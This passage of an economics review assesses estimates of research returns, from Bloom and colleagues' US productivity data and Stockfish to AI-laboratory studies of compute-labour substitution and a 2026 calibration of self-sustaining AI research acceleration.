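The best-known application is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured American research effort as investment in intellectual property divided by the average earnings of highly educated men. Between 1948 and 2014 this measure grew by 5.15 per cent a year, while total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of 0.27.

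Their own central estimate was 0.32, which corresponds to a β of 3.1 if λ is 1. They used a longer record and compared research productivity, meaning growth per unit of effort, in an early and a late period. They then divided the proportional fall in research productivity by the proportional rise in total factor productivity. If growth is steady, research productivity falls as fast as effort rises, so this method gives the same answer as dividing the growth rates.

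Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular industries, products and firms. Doubling the density of computer chips, for instance, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But they could study only technologies for which they could identify the relevant research. They considered studying the price of light, which had fallen enormously, but gave up because the improvement came from many technologies, including electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

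Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how one measures progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on an early version, asked why a constant growth rate should be the benchmark. If researchers add the same absolute amount to productivity every year, the growth rate falls because the total is larger. In the Jones equation, this corresponds to a β of 1. However, a β of 3.1 implies that the absolute additions shrink too. Once productivity has doubled, the same number of researchers would add less than a quarter as much each year as before.

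### Two series that rise together

The growth ratio gives r but not β or λ. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, their logarithms are straight lines over time, so no statistical method can separate their effects on the growth rate. Economists call this collinearity. The following hypothetical cases all fit an economy in which effort grows by 5.15 per cent a year and productivity by 1.41 per cent. They differ in what would happen if research effort suddenly doubled and then grew at its old rate.

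| λ | β | r | Productivity growth just after the doubling | Extra productivity after ten years | Extra productivity eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1.4% | None | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.27 | 2.0% | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 2.8% | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 7.3 | 0.27 | 5.6% | 16% | 21% |

A government planning to double its research would want to rule out the case in the first row. It would also want to know λ as well as r, because λ determines how soon the benefits arrive.

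Real growth is never perfectly steady, and the irregularities contain some information about λ and β. Erdil and colleagues calculated how much there is in the American data. The two series have a correlation of 0.974. For the purpose of separating β from λ, a correlation of ρ reduces the number of useful observations from n to about

$$n(1-\rho^2)=67\times(1-0.974^2)\approx 3$$

The 67 yearly observations are therefore worth about three uncorrelated ones.

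They then fitted a version of the Jones equation in which productivity also moves at random from year to year. They used maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed history most probable. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of growth was not practical because productivity fell between 1976 and 1983. The estimates were 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51) and 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82).

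These give an r of 0.245, close to the earlier figures. To check its precision, Erdil and colleagues repeated the estimation 100 times on resampled data. In six runs λ was negative, which would mean that research slows progress. With those runs included, the standard error of r was 17.4, too large for the estimate to be useful. Without them, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error was 0.056.

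The data also did not rule out the first row of the table, since a test of whether λ was zero gave a p-value of 0.13. If measured research effort had no influence on productivity, chance alone would produce an apparent connection at least this strong about 13 times in 100. Economists usually want a figure below 5 in 100.

Research may still affect productivity. The British tax threshold gives much better evidence that research leads to inventions, but it concerns a few thousand firms and cannot show whether national spending on intellectual property measures the effort that raises national productivity. The two national series do not themselves give grounds for believing that λ is well above zero, but someone who accepts this for other reasons can still trust an r of roughly 0.25 to 0.32 and the conclusion that β is large.

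Erdil and colleagues thought their result strengthened a 2021 criticism by Alexey Guzey and others that the findings depended too much on how Bloom and colleagues measured research effort. The measure of progress can matter as much, because any error in the figures for output, labour or capital changes the estimate of total factor productivity. One study using official output figures put China's productivity growth at 3.6 per cent a year from 1978 to 2004. An international dataset with a higher figure for China's 1978 output implied growth close to zero. With the same research effort, r would be positive in the first case and about zero in the second.

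### A chess program with daily data

Stockfish, an open-source chess program, offers a better test because its developers record their work in detail. They test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed each day to measure research effort. These tests are a form of experimental compute, which is computing used to try out research ideas.

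The output was algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of play. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of strength in chess, using an estimate that doubling the computer's speed raises the rating by 99 points. This gave them 255 observations of efficiency since 2013.

The table compares the results with those for the American economy. Standard errors are in brackets, and the American estimate of r leaves out the runs with a negative λ.

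| | US economy | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r, fitted equation | 0.251 (0.056) | 0.825 (0.15) |
| r, growth ratio | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

The Stockfish estimates are more precise because testing did not rise in step with efficiency, which makes it possible to separate β from λ. They also provide some evidence that research effort matters. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80 per cent of the observations, it predicted the rest slightly better than a version with λ fixed at zero.

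For Stockfish, the growth ratio is almost three times the fitted estimate. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and 55 divided by 23 is 2.4. But that calculation assumes that efficiency could have continued to grow by 55 per cent a year with the same growth in testing. According to the fitted equation, it could not. The growth rate of efficiency should itself change each year by about

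$$\lambda g_I-\beta g_A=0.392\times 23\%-0.476\times 55\%\approx -17\%$$

Progress was therefore slowing, as one would expect in a project that had found the easiest improvements first. If testing kept growing at 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at 0.825 times that rate, or 19 per cent.

The growth ratio works better for the American economy because the record is long and λ appears to be larger. In the Jones equation, the effect of a technology's starting point fades at a rate equal to λ times the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish this rate is about 9 per cent a year, so half of the effect remains after nearly eight years, which is most of the period studied. For the United States, the fitted values imply that half of the effect disappears in ten years, and the record covers 66 years.

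The estimate of 0.825 also has problems. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when it adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues allowed for such jumps in their model, but they warned that estimates of all three parameters depend substantially on the assumptions about random variation. The number of tests also leaves out other contributions, such as ideas from research on other game-playing programs.

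Simultaneity is harder to deal with. People may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. They may also run more tests when improvements become hard to find, which would make testing look less effective. A power cut that shut down many of the computers might serve as an instrument. Erdil and colleagues looked for a suitable instrument but found none with enough data, so the evidence that testing caused the progress is weaker than a p-value of 0.004 suggests.

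### Four software fields with little data

For most kinds of software, nobody has recorded progress this closely. Erdil and colleagues examined four fields for which they had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years:

- Computer vision programs interpret images.
- Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Here the measure of progress was how little experience a program needed.
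- SAT solvers determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
- Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers on each subject.

One rate of improvement is not enough to determine the equation's parameters, so they were estimated using Bayesian methods, which start with a range of plausible values and narrow it using the data. The starting range was very wide, with a 90 per cent chance that r was between 0.03 and 37.5. The table shows the narrowed ranges.

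| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval for r | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

In theories where better technology leads to more research, if effort rises in proportion to technology, growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below. All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and that field has some of the weakest data. Its doubling time is based on a study's conclusion that better software had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years.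 The Stockfish estimate is below 1, but by little more than one standard error.

The true uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because they assume that the Jones equation is correct, and a single observation cannot test it. The starting assumptions also treated steady growth as the typical case, which probably helps explain why the medians are fairly close to the growth ratios. Assuming steady growth can be misleading in a young field, as the Stockfish case shows.

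The estimate of r also depends on which researchers are counted. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose work also involved deep learning, the use of large neural networks. A count of everyone in computer vision would have started larger and probably grown more slowly, and slower growth would have given a higher r.

### Who becomes a researcher

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimated in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the number of American researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, those who joined later would have added less per person.

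Ekerdt and Wu measured this effect with a model in which people decide first whether to go to college and then whether to do research. They estimated it from earnings, assuming that pay reflects ability. The most direct evidence came from job changes between 2013 and 2015. People who stayed in research earned about 6 per cent more than those who moved into or out of it, which suggests that people on the margin between research and other work were less able researchers than average.

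The model implies that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 per cent, so six times as many people supplied only about three times as much effective research. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers declined, which slightly raised the average. Dividing by average earnings, as Bloom and colleagues do, does not correct for the fall, because average earnings decline along with ability.

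This matters for forecasts because average ability should stop falling once the share of researchers in the workforce stops rising, whereas a high β slows growth permanently. Ekerdt and Wu found that separating the two effects made predicted long-run growth 1.85 times higher in a broad class of models. In Jones's original model, that adds about half a percentage point a year. In a newer summary using data up to 2021, they conclude that research productivity, adjusted for ability, has fallen half as much as earlier studies reported.

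Ekerdt and Wu's earnings data follow individual job changers only in the 2010s, so the estimate for 1960 depends on an assumed distribution of ability. Other evidence points in the same direction. In a supplement from July 2026, they found that Americans who became scientists or engineers had lower test scores in the later of two generations, with no such change among other workers. They also found that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The patent evidence is less conclusive, because newer inventors may have to learn more before they can contribute.

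### Fewer ideas or less growth from other sources

Bloom and colleagues compared research directly with growth, so their results cannot show whether research now produces fewer ideas or ideas now add less to growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied these two steps separately, using 45 years of patent data on all American firms. Patents per unit of research rose, and the elasticity of patents with respect to research stayed flat or increased. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster labour productivity growth, and this relationship remained fairly steady. But average labour productivity growth declined among firms with the same growth in patents.

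Suppose new patents add half a percentage point to a firm's annual productivity growth in both 1985 and 2015, while everything else adds 1.5 points in 1985 and 0.5 in 2015. Total growth falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An economist who divided total growth by a constant research budget would conclude that research had become half as productive, although its contribution to growth had not changed.

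The policy conclusions would also differ. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, more and better researchers would be enough to revive productivity growth. If Fort and colleagues are right, whatever has been holding back growth from other sources would also hold back much of that additional research.

The rise in patents per unit of research is weak evidence that research has become more productive, because firms may be patenting a larger share of their discoveries, as semiconductor companies did in the 1980s. The steady link between patents and productivity growth is stronger evidence, since an increase in trivial patents should have weakened it. However, firms growing for other reasons may patent more, and the study covers only patented ideas.

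### Pooled estimates of the two exponents

Other estimates of β vary widely. Ekerdt and Wu's data would give 1.8 with no correction for ability and λ set at 1, compared with 3.1 for Bloom and colleagues. Ekerdt and Wu also list published values that, in the notation used here, range from 0.12 to 20. The lowest comes from Peters's (2019) study of places in Germany that took in people expelled from elsewhere after the Second World War, and the highest is one of three values that Jones considered in 2002.

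Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira combined many such estimates in two meta-analyses. As Erdil and colleagues summarise them, the first, from 2018, found that returns to a larger stock of ideas diminish only weakly, which suggests that β is positive but small. The second, from 2020, found that returns to additional research effort diminish fairly strongly, which suggests that λ is well below 1. These results are closer to the pattern for Stockfish than to the large β estimated for the American economy, but they do not determine r, because a small λ divided by a small β can take almost any value.

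Averaging results across studies reduces the effect of chance errors but does not help with collinearity. Studies based on two steadily rising series provide little information about either exponent, even when combined.

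## Research functions fitted to AI laboratories

AI research uses two main inputs, people and computing, but each of the software estimates in the last section measured only one. Outsiders also can't observe how much a laboratory discovers in a year. The newest studies therefore estimate much of the research function from what laboratories buy, assuming they spend their money sensibly.

### Two Cobb-Douglas functions

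The earliest of these studies, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), could still measure output because it used published models. It collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and measured each one's contribution by its improvement over the baseline models of the time. It gave more credit for gains at higher levels of accuracy, so a rise from 80 to 84 per cent counts as 0.27 and a rise from 60 to 64 per cent as 0.17.

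The inputs were the computing used to train each model and the human capital of its authors. A neural network estimated human capital by predicting a paper's citations and its journal's standing from the authors' earlier records. In a Cobb-Douglas function fitted to 136 of the models, the elasticity of progress was 0.15 to 0.18 with respect to computing and 0.28 to 0.30 with respect to human capital. Across all versions of the function, computing accounted for 29 to 44 per cent of the sum of the two elasticities. In American academic science and engineering, equipment generally accounts for less than 20 per cent of research spending.

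These are cross-section estimates, so the estimated effect of computing may include the effects of other advantages of well-funded teams. The data also cover only the training of the published model, not experimental compute such as the failed runs and small tests that came before it.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, did not estimate the elasticities at all. Their function is

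$$Y=A\,K^{0.2}L^{0.8}$$

where K is the stock of computing power in the United States and L is the number of people in computing occupations. The exponent on labour is the share of value added that American research organisations pay to their employees, about 0.8, and computing gets the rest. Only A, which sets the height of the curve, comes from fitting the equation to the data.

Computing power doubled roughly every two years. With an exponent of 0.2, that alone would double output every ten years, which is about how fast AI papers and patents grew. The function accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents, but only 66 to 79 per cent in measures of AI performance. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of benchmarks grew faster, doubling every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI research used a growing share of the country's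 computing, whereas their function assumes a constant share. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 1 per cent of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022.

The exponents were fixed in advance, so the function could have failed to fit, and its good fit for patents is some evidence in its favor. The fit is still weak evidence for an exponent of 0.2, because computing, employment and patents all rose steadily, and a lower exponent with a faster-growing stock of AI computing could fit just as well.

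### The elasticity of substitution

A Cobb-Douglas function also fixes in advance how easily one input can replace another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its computing per researcher when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing.

Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on researchers and half on computing. The table shows how the laboratory responds if the price of computing halves, and what it would gain from ten times as many researchers with the same amount of computing.

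| σ | Computing per researcher after the price halves | Computing's share of spending after the price halves | Research effort with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 33% | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | 41% | × 1.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | × 2 | 50% | × 3.2 |
| 2 | × 4 | 67% | × 4.3 |

Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With complements, the scarce input eventually becomes a bottleneck. At a σ of 0.5, hiring alone could never more than double this laboratory's research effort, but there is no such limit at a σ of 1 or more.

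Besiroglu and his co-authors tested their Cobb-Douglas assumption and found values of σ close to 1, but their test covered the training of published models, not a laboratory's research as a whole. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI still knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch looked to other parts of the economy and gave an estimate for manufacturing as an example.

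### Four laboratories and two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. The panel covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The regressions have 27 yearly observations, although the periods listed in the paper add up to only 25.

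They assumed that each laboratory chooses the cheapest mix of people and computing for the amount of research it wants to do. If E is research computing, H the number of employees, w the wage and p the price of a unit of computing, then

$$\log\frac{E}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\log\frac{w}{p}$$

The equation relates the ratio of the two inputs, researchers and computing, to the ratio of their prices, with a separate constant for each company, so it needs no measure of discoveries. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58, which implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

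Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best one. As those models grow, each useful test takes more computing. In this version the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research computing divided by the computing used to train the company's models, T. The equation becomes

$$\log\frac{E}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\log\frac{w}{p}+(1-\sigma)\log T$$

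The estimate of σ was now −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both answers. For example, over several years at a hypothetical company, wages stay the same, the price of computing falls by 90%, staff grows fourfold, and training and research computing each grow 400-fold.

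| | Computing as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls to a tenth | Rises 40-fold |
| Units per employee | Rise 100-fold | Fall to a quarter |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.38 |

An experiment costs 40 times as much because it needs 400 times the computing at a tenth of the price. In the first column, the company bought far more computing as it became cheap, while in the second it bought somewhat fewer experiments per employee as they became very expensive. The two values of σ differ because they rest on different assumptions about what an experiment is, and the purchases alone are not enough to determine which is right.

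### How much the estimates can bear

The next table gives Whitfill and Wu's main estimates and their checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Observations | σ, computing | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
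| Different calculation of computing prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the last column but not for the one before it. With a different calculation of computing prices, σ falls below 1, so the inputs change from strong substitutes to weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a value of 1.

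The standard errors in the table probably understate the uncertainty, because the usual adjustment for repeated observations of the same firm is unreliable with only four firms. A second set of standard errors, which accounts for uncertainty in the data, is about twice as large for the main estimates.

There are considerable doubts about the data. The headcounts include everyone on the payroll, not just researchers. Reliable wage data come only from DeepMind's accounts for 2014–23 and OpenAI's for 2016–18, when it was a nonprofit. The other wages come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of computing is the rental rate for the chips that Whitfill and Wu thought each company was probably using.

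The figure for research computing is the weakest. *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would change only the constants, not σ. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

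Fixing the ratio affects the second equation most, because it also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they in effect assumed one of the equation's two inputs had never changed. Research computing, on the left side, is then a third of the training computing on the right. Having the same series on both sides helps to explain why the equation accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. Once training computing is held fixed, σ can be estimated only from how headcount moved with prices.

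The fixed ratio also weakens an argument for preferring the second equation. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first equation were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ. But with a fixed ratio, any random variation in a company's training compute affects both sides of the equation, so the estimate would shift even if the first equation were correct.

Neither equation has a separate constant for each year. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper. Companies also trained much larger models, partly for reasons unrelated to price, such as the discovery that large models work well. In the first equation, all of that growth counts as an effect of cheaper computing. Using local wages as an instrument addresses the possibility that more productive researchers both earn more and use more computing, but it cannot separate the effect of prices from the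 effects of everything else that changed steadily over the decade.

In an online discussion of the work, Whitfill agreed that σ may not be constant over time. If it isn't, an estimate from 2014–24 would be a poor guide to laboratories that have since become many times larger.

### Cost shares as elasticities

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive. They avoid needing σ by considering only how research responds to small changes from a laboratory's current position. This requires the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input, which they take from the laboratory's budget.

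Suppose a laboratory spends 60 per cent of its research budget on computing and 40 per cent on researchers. If the last dollar spent on computing had added more to its research than the last dollar spent on researchers, it should have moved money from one to the other. A laboratory that has minimised its costs therefore gets the same from the last dollar of each. If doubling both inputs also doubles research effort, 1 per cent more computing costs 0.6 per cent of the budget and adds 0.6 per cent to effort. The elasticity equals the cost share. Growth in research effort is then an average of the growth in each input, weighted by its share of spending:

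$$g_I=\sum_j S_j\,g_j$$

S is an input's cost share and g is its growth rate. If computing triples in a year and the number of researchers doubles, the laboratory's research effort rises about 2.6-fold.

The method requires only budgets, but it assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. A company that cannot get enough chips would gain more from another dollar of computing than from another dollar of wages, so computing's cost share would understate its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when firms do not minimise costs exactly, the shares reflect what the firms believe about the value of each input.

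The available figures for computing's share differ widely.

| Source of the estimate | Share of computing or capital |
|---|---|
| Payroll of American research organisations (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 20% |
| Performance of computer-vision models (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 29–44% |
| OpenAI's reported spending in 2024 (Whitfill) | 59% |

The last figure comes from a report, which Whitfill cited, that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing. The three sources cover different organisations and periods, so the increase down the table does not show that any one laboratory's share has risen. If it has, the cause is again ambiguous, because computing's share rises when computing gets cheaper and the inputs are substitutes, but also when experiments get more expensive and the inputs are complements.

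### The calibration of September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues then asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human labour or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better models speed up research and the research produces better models. They measured capabilities by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

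$$r\times u\times s>1$$

Here r is the returns to research effort, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and s is the number of points gained per unit of proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency. One more point eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by r × u, which adds r × u × s points to the index. If r × u × s is greater than one, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

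For r they used the growth-ratio method. An estimate from 2024 suggested that algorithmic efficiency in language models triples every year. They took research effort to triple as well, so

$$r=\frac{\log 3}{\log 3}=1$$

The value of s is about 6.5, estimated by regressing models' scores on the natural logarithm of their training compute. Doubling compute is associated with a score about 4.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute would.

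If r is 1 and s is 6.5, the condition holds when u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to raise the company's research effort by more than about 15 per cent to meet the condition.

There is almost no direct evidence on u, so they made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's own staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

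$$u=\frac{\log 4}{16}\approx 0.09$$

or 9 per cent per point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold.

Few of the numbers behind this comparison are measurements of what the formula requires.

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | × 3 a year | Estimate for language models published in 2024 |
| Growth in researchers | × 3 a year | Top of a range of 2 to 3 for staff at leading companies |
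| Growth in experimental compute | × 3 a year | Growth in the world's stock of AI chips, about × 3.3 |
| Growth in AI systems' own research work | Left out | Guess that its cost share is still small |
| Points per unit of algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 | Regression on training computing |
| Productivity gain by early 2025 | None | Inconclusive studies |
| Productivity gain by 2026 | × 4 | Staff survey, probably too high |

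Assuming that every input triples removes the need to know the cost shares, because research effort then triples whatever they are. However, it makes r depend on a few rounded growth rates. The growth-ratio method can also give misleading results when growth is not steady, as it did for Stockfish.

Others have reached different conclusions about r from similar evidence. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), gives annual growth rates of about 1.3 for computing, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency, with a computing elasticity of about two-thirds. Those figures imply an r of about 0.96, which is the return when computing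 and labour grow together. If only labour grew, its elasticity of one-third would reduce the return to about 0.3.

The survey behind the 9 per cent figure was about Claude Mythos Preview, but the calculation uses a different model's score. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the true figure to be lower, because engineers who work four times as fast do not produce four times the research if they still have to wait for experiments. On the other hand, the figure is an average over 16 points, and they think recent improvements have raised research productivity more than earlier ones did.

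They also suggest estimating u as the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers, multiplied by γ, a measure of how far a more capable system can replace a larger quantity of computing. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, u would reach 15 per cent only if running AI researchers took up half of all research spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share.

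### What outsiders cannot measure

Most published headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. Suppose a company grows from 200 employees, half of them researchers, to 1,200, a third of them researchers. Its workforce has grown sixfold but its research staff only fourfold, so an economist using the headcount would overstate the growth in research effort and understate r. Whitfill and Wu assumed that the share of researchers stayed constant, which is unlikely in companies that were starting to sell products.

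Estimates of the share of computing used for experiments conflict. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three implies 25 per cent for research. The sources may define experiments differently, since Epoch counted any training that did not directly shape a released model as experimental. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models are close to Epoch's. Even a reliable division of computing would not give the cost shares, which also depend on salaries and other spending.

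There are no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, but it could now be anything from a trivial amount to most of the total. An input growing this fast would substantially raise the growth of research effort even if it made up only a small share of costs.

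More spending on AI agents that do research may also bring quickly diminishing returns. Cunningham and other researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, which isn't enough to estimate a general elasticity.

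Total research budgets would be useful only with a suitable deflator, and none exists for AI research. The price of computing falls quickly while wages do not. If a laboratory triples its budget in a year, still divides it equally between wages and computing, and faces wages 10 per cent higher and computing prices 30 per cent lower, it can employ about 2.7 times as much labour and buy about 4.3 times as much computing.

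| Deflator | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| Wages | × 2.7 |
| Equal weights | × 3.4 |
| Computing prices | × 4.3 |

The deflator should weight input prices by their cost shares, so it requires the same missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to build their own price index and publish it with their annual research spending.

Output is no easier to measure. Algorithmic efficiency, like total factor productivity, is usually measured as a residual, the improvement in AI that growth in training computing does not explain. This calculation depends on computing figures that have been uncertain for models released since 2024. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency include 3-fold for the first stage of training, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole training process.

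Progress also seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If new algorithms work best with large amounts of computing, a laboratory with a fixed supply would gain less from them than the value of 6.5 implies.

Better estimates of σ would require deliberately changing the inputs. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, but this would be expensive. It could save money by varying the number of AI systems instead of people. The cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

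### Simulation models

Models of AI's effect on the economy use the same parameters but mostly assume their values. Besiroglu and his co-authors put their elasticities for computer vision into a growth model and calculated that American productivity would grow by 2.1 to 2.4 per cent a year if all research came to depend on computing as much as computer vision does. They set the model's exponent for the existing stock of ideas at a half after surveying earlier estimates for other kinds of research.

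Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger simulation that links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. It represents software and hardware research with a semi-endogenous growth model, the same family as the Jones equation, so continued progress requires rising research effort. Users can adjust Epoch AI's default values for the returns to research and for how strongly AI and human work complement each other. The model combines computing and algorithms into one quantity, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not capture improvements that vary with scale.

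*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model in which the tasks in AI research are complements. The model adds two elasticities that would have to be estimated. One measures how much improvements in technology raise the research that AI systems do per unit of computing, and the other measures how much they reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. The paper cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that experimental compute is a bottleneck, but does not model it.

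These simulations show what follows from a given r or σ. They provide no new evidence about either value, so several models may produce the same result only because they use the same borrowed estimate.

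## What the record implies for fitted AI research functions

Estimates of what research yields have often changed by a factor of two or more when economists found a better comparison or a better measure. Few of the AI estimates have been tested this way. The last column of the table gives the result from a simple design and then from an improved one. The figures are elasticities unless otherwise noted.

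| Case | Output | Input | Source of variation | Main bias | Change with a better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, large US firms | Patents | Research spending | Between firms, then within them | Lasting advantages of big spenders | 0.8–1.04 to 0.3–0.6 |
| Productivity, US scientific firms | Sales | Research capital | Between firms, then within them | Simultaneity and attenuation | 0.19 to 0.02 |
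| Productivity, French scientific firms | Value added | Research capital | Between firms | Double counting of researchers | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Depreciation, US manufacturers | Market value | Research capital | Between firms | Assumed depreciation rate | Rate of 15% to 27.5% |
| Spillovers, listed US firms | Market value | Neighbours' research | Tax changes | Shared opportunities | 0.32 to 0.10 |
| Three-stage model, France | Output per worker | Patents predicted from research | Between firms | Doubtful exclusions | 0.13 to 0.09 |
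| Firm size, US business units | Research relative to sales | Company size | Between units | Industry differences | Slightly positive to none |
| British tax relief | Research spending | Cost of research | Size limit | Firms short of cash respond most | 1–2 to about 4 |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Research effort | Over time | Two series that rise together | r of 0.27 to 0.25 |
| Stockfish | Algorithmic efficiency | Tests | Over time | Unsteady growth | r of 2.4 to 0.83 |
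| Four AI laboratories | Computing per employee | Relative prices | Within companies over time | Common trends | σ of 2.58 or −0.10, depending on what counts as an experiment |
| 2026 calibration | Algorithmic efficiency | Staff and computing | Growth rates | Growth in training compute | Not yet tested |

In all these cases the knowledge is unobserved, and people chose the inputs with some idea of what they would get. Better designs moved the estimates in both directions. Removing permanent differences between firms lowered them, while correcting for double counting or using a tax threshold raised them. A forecaster therefore can't correct an AI estimate by assuming that such estimates are usually too high or usually too low.

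Not every change in the last column corrects a mistake. The within-firm patent estimates, for example, may themselves be too low. For the American economy, r hardly changed, but the same data were not enough to establish that research effort had any effect.

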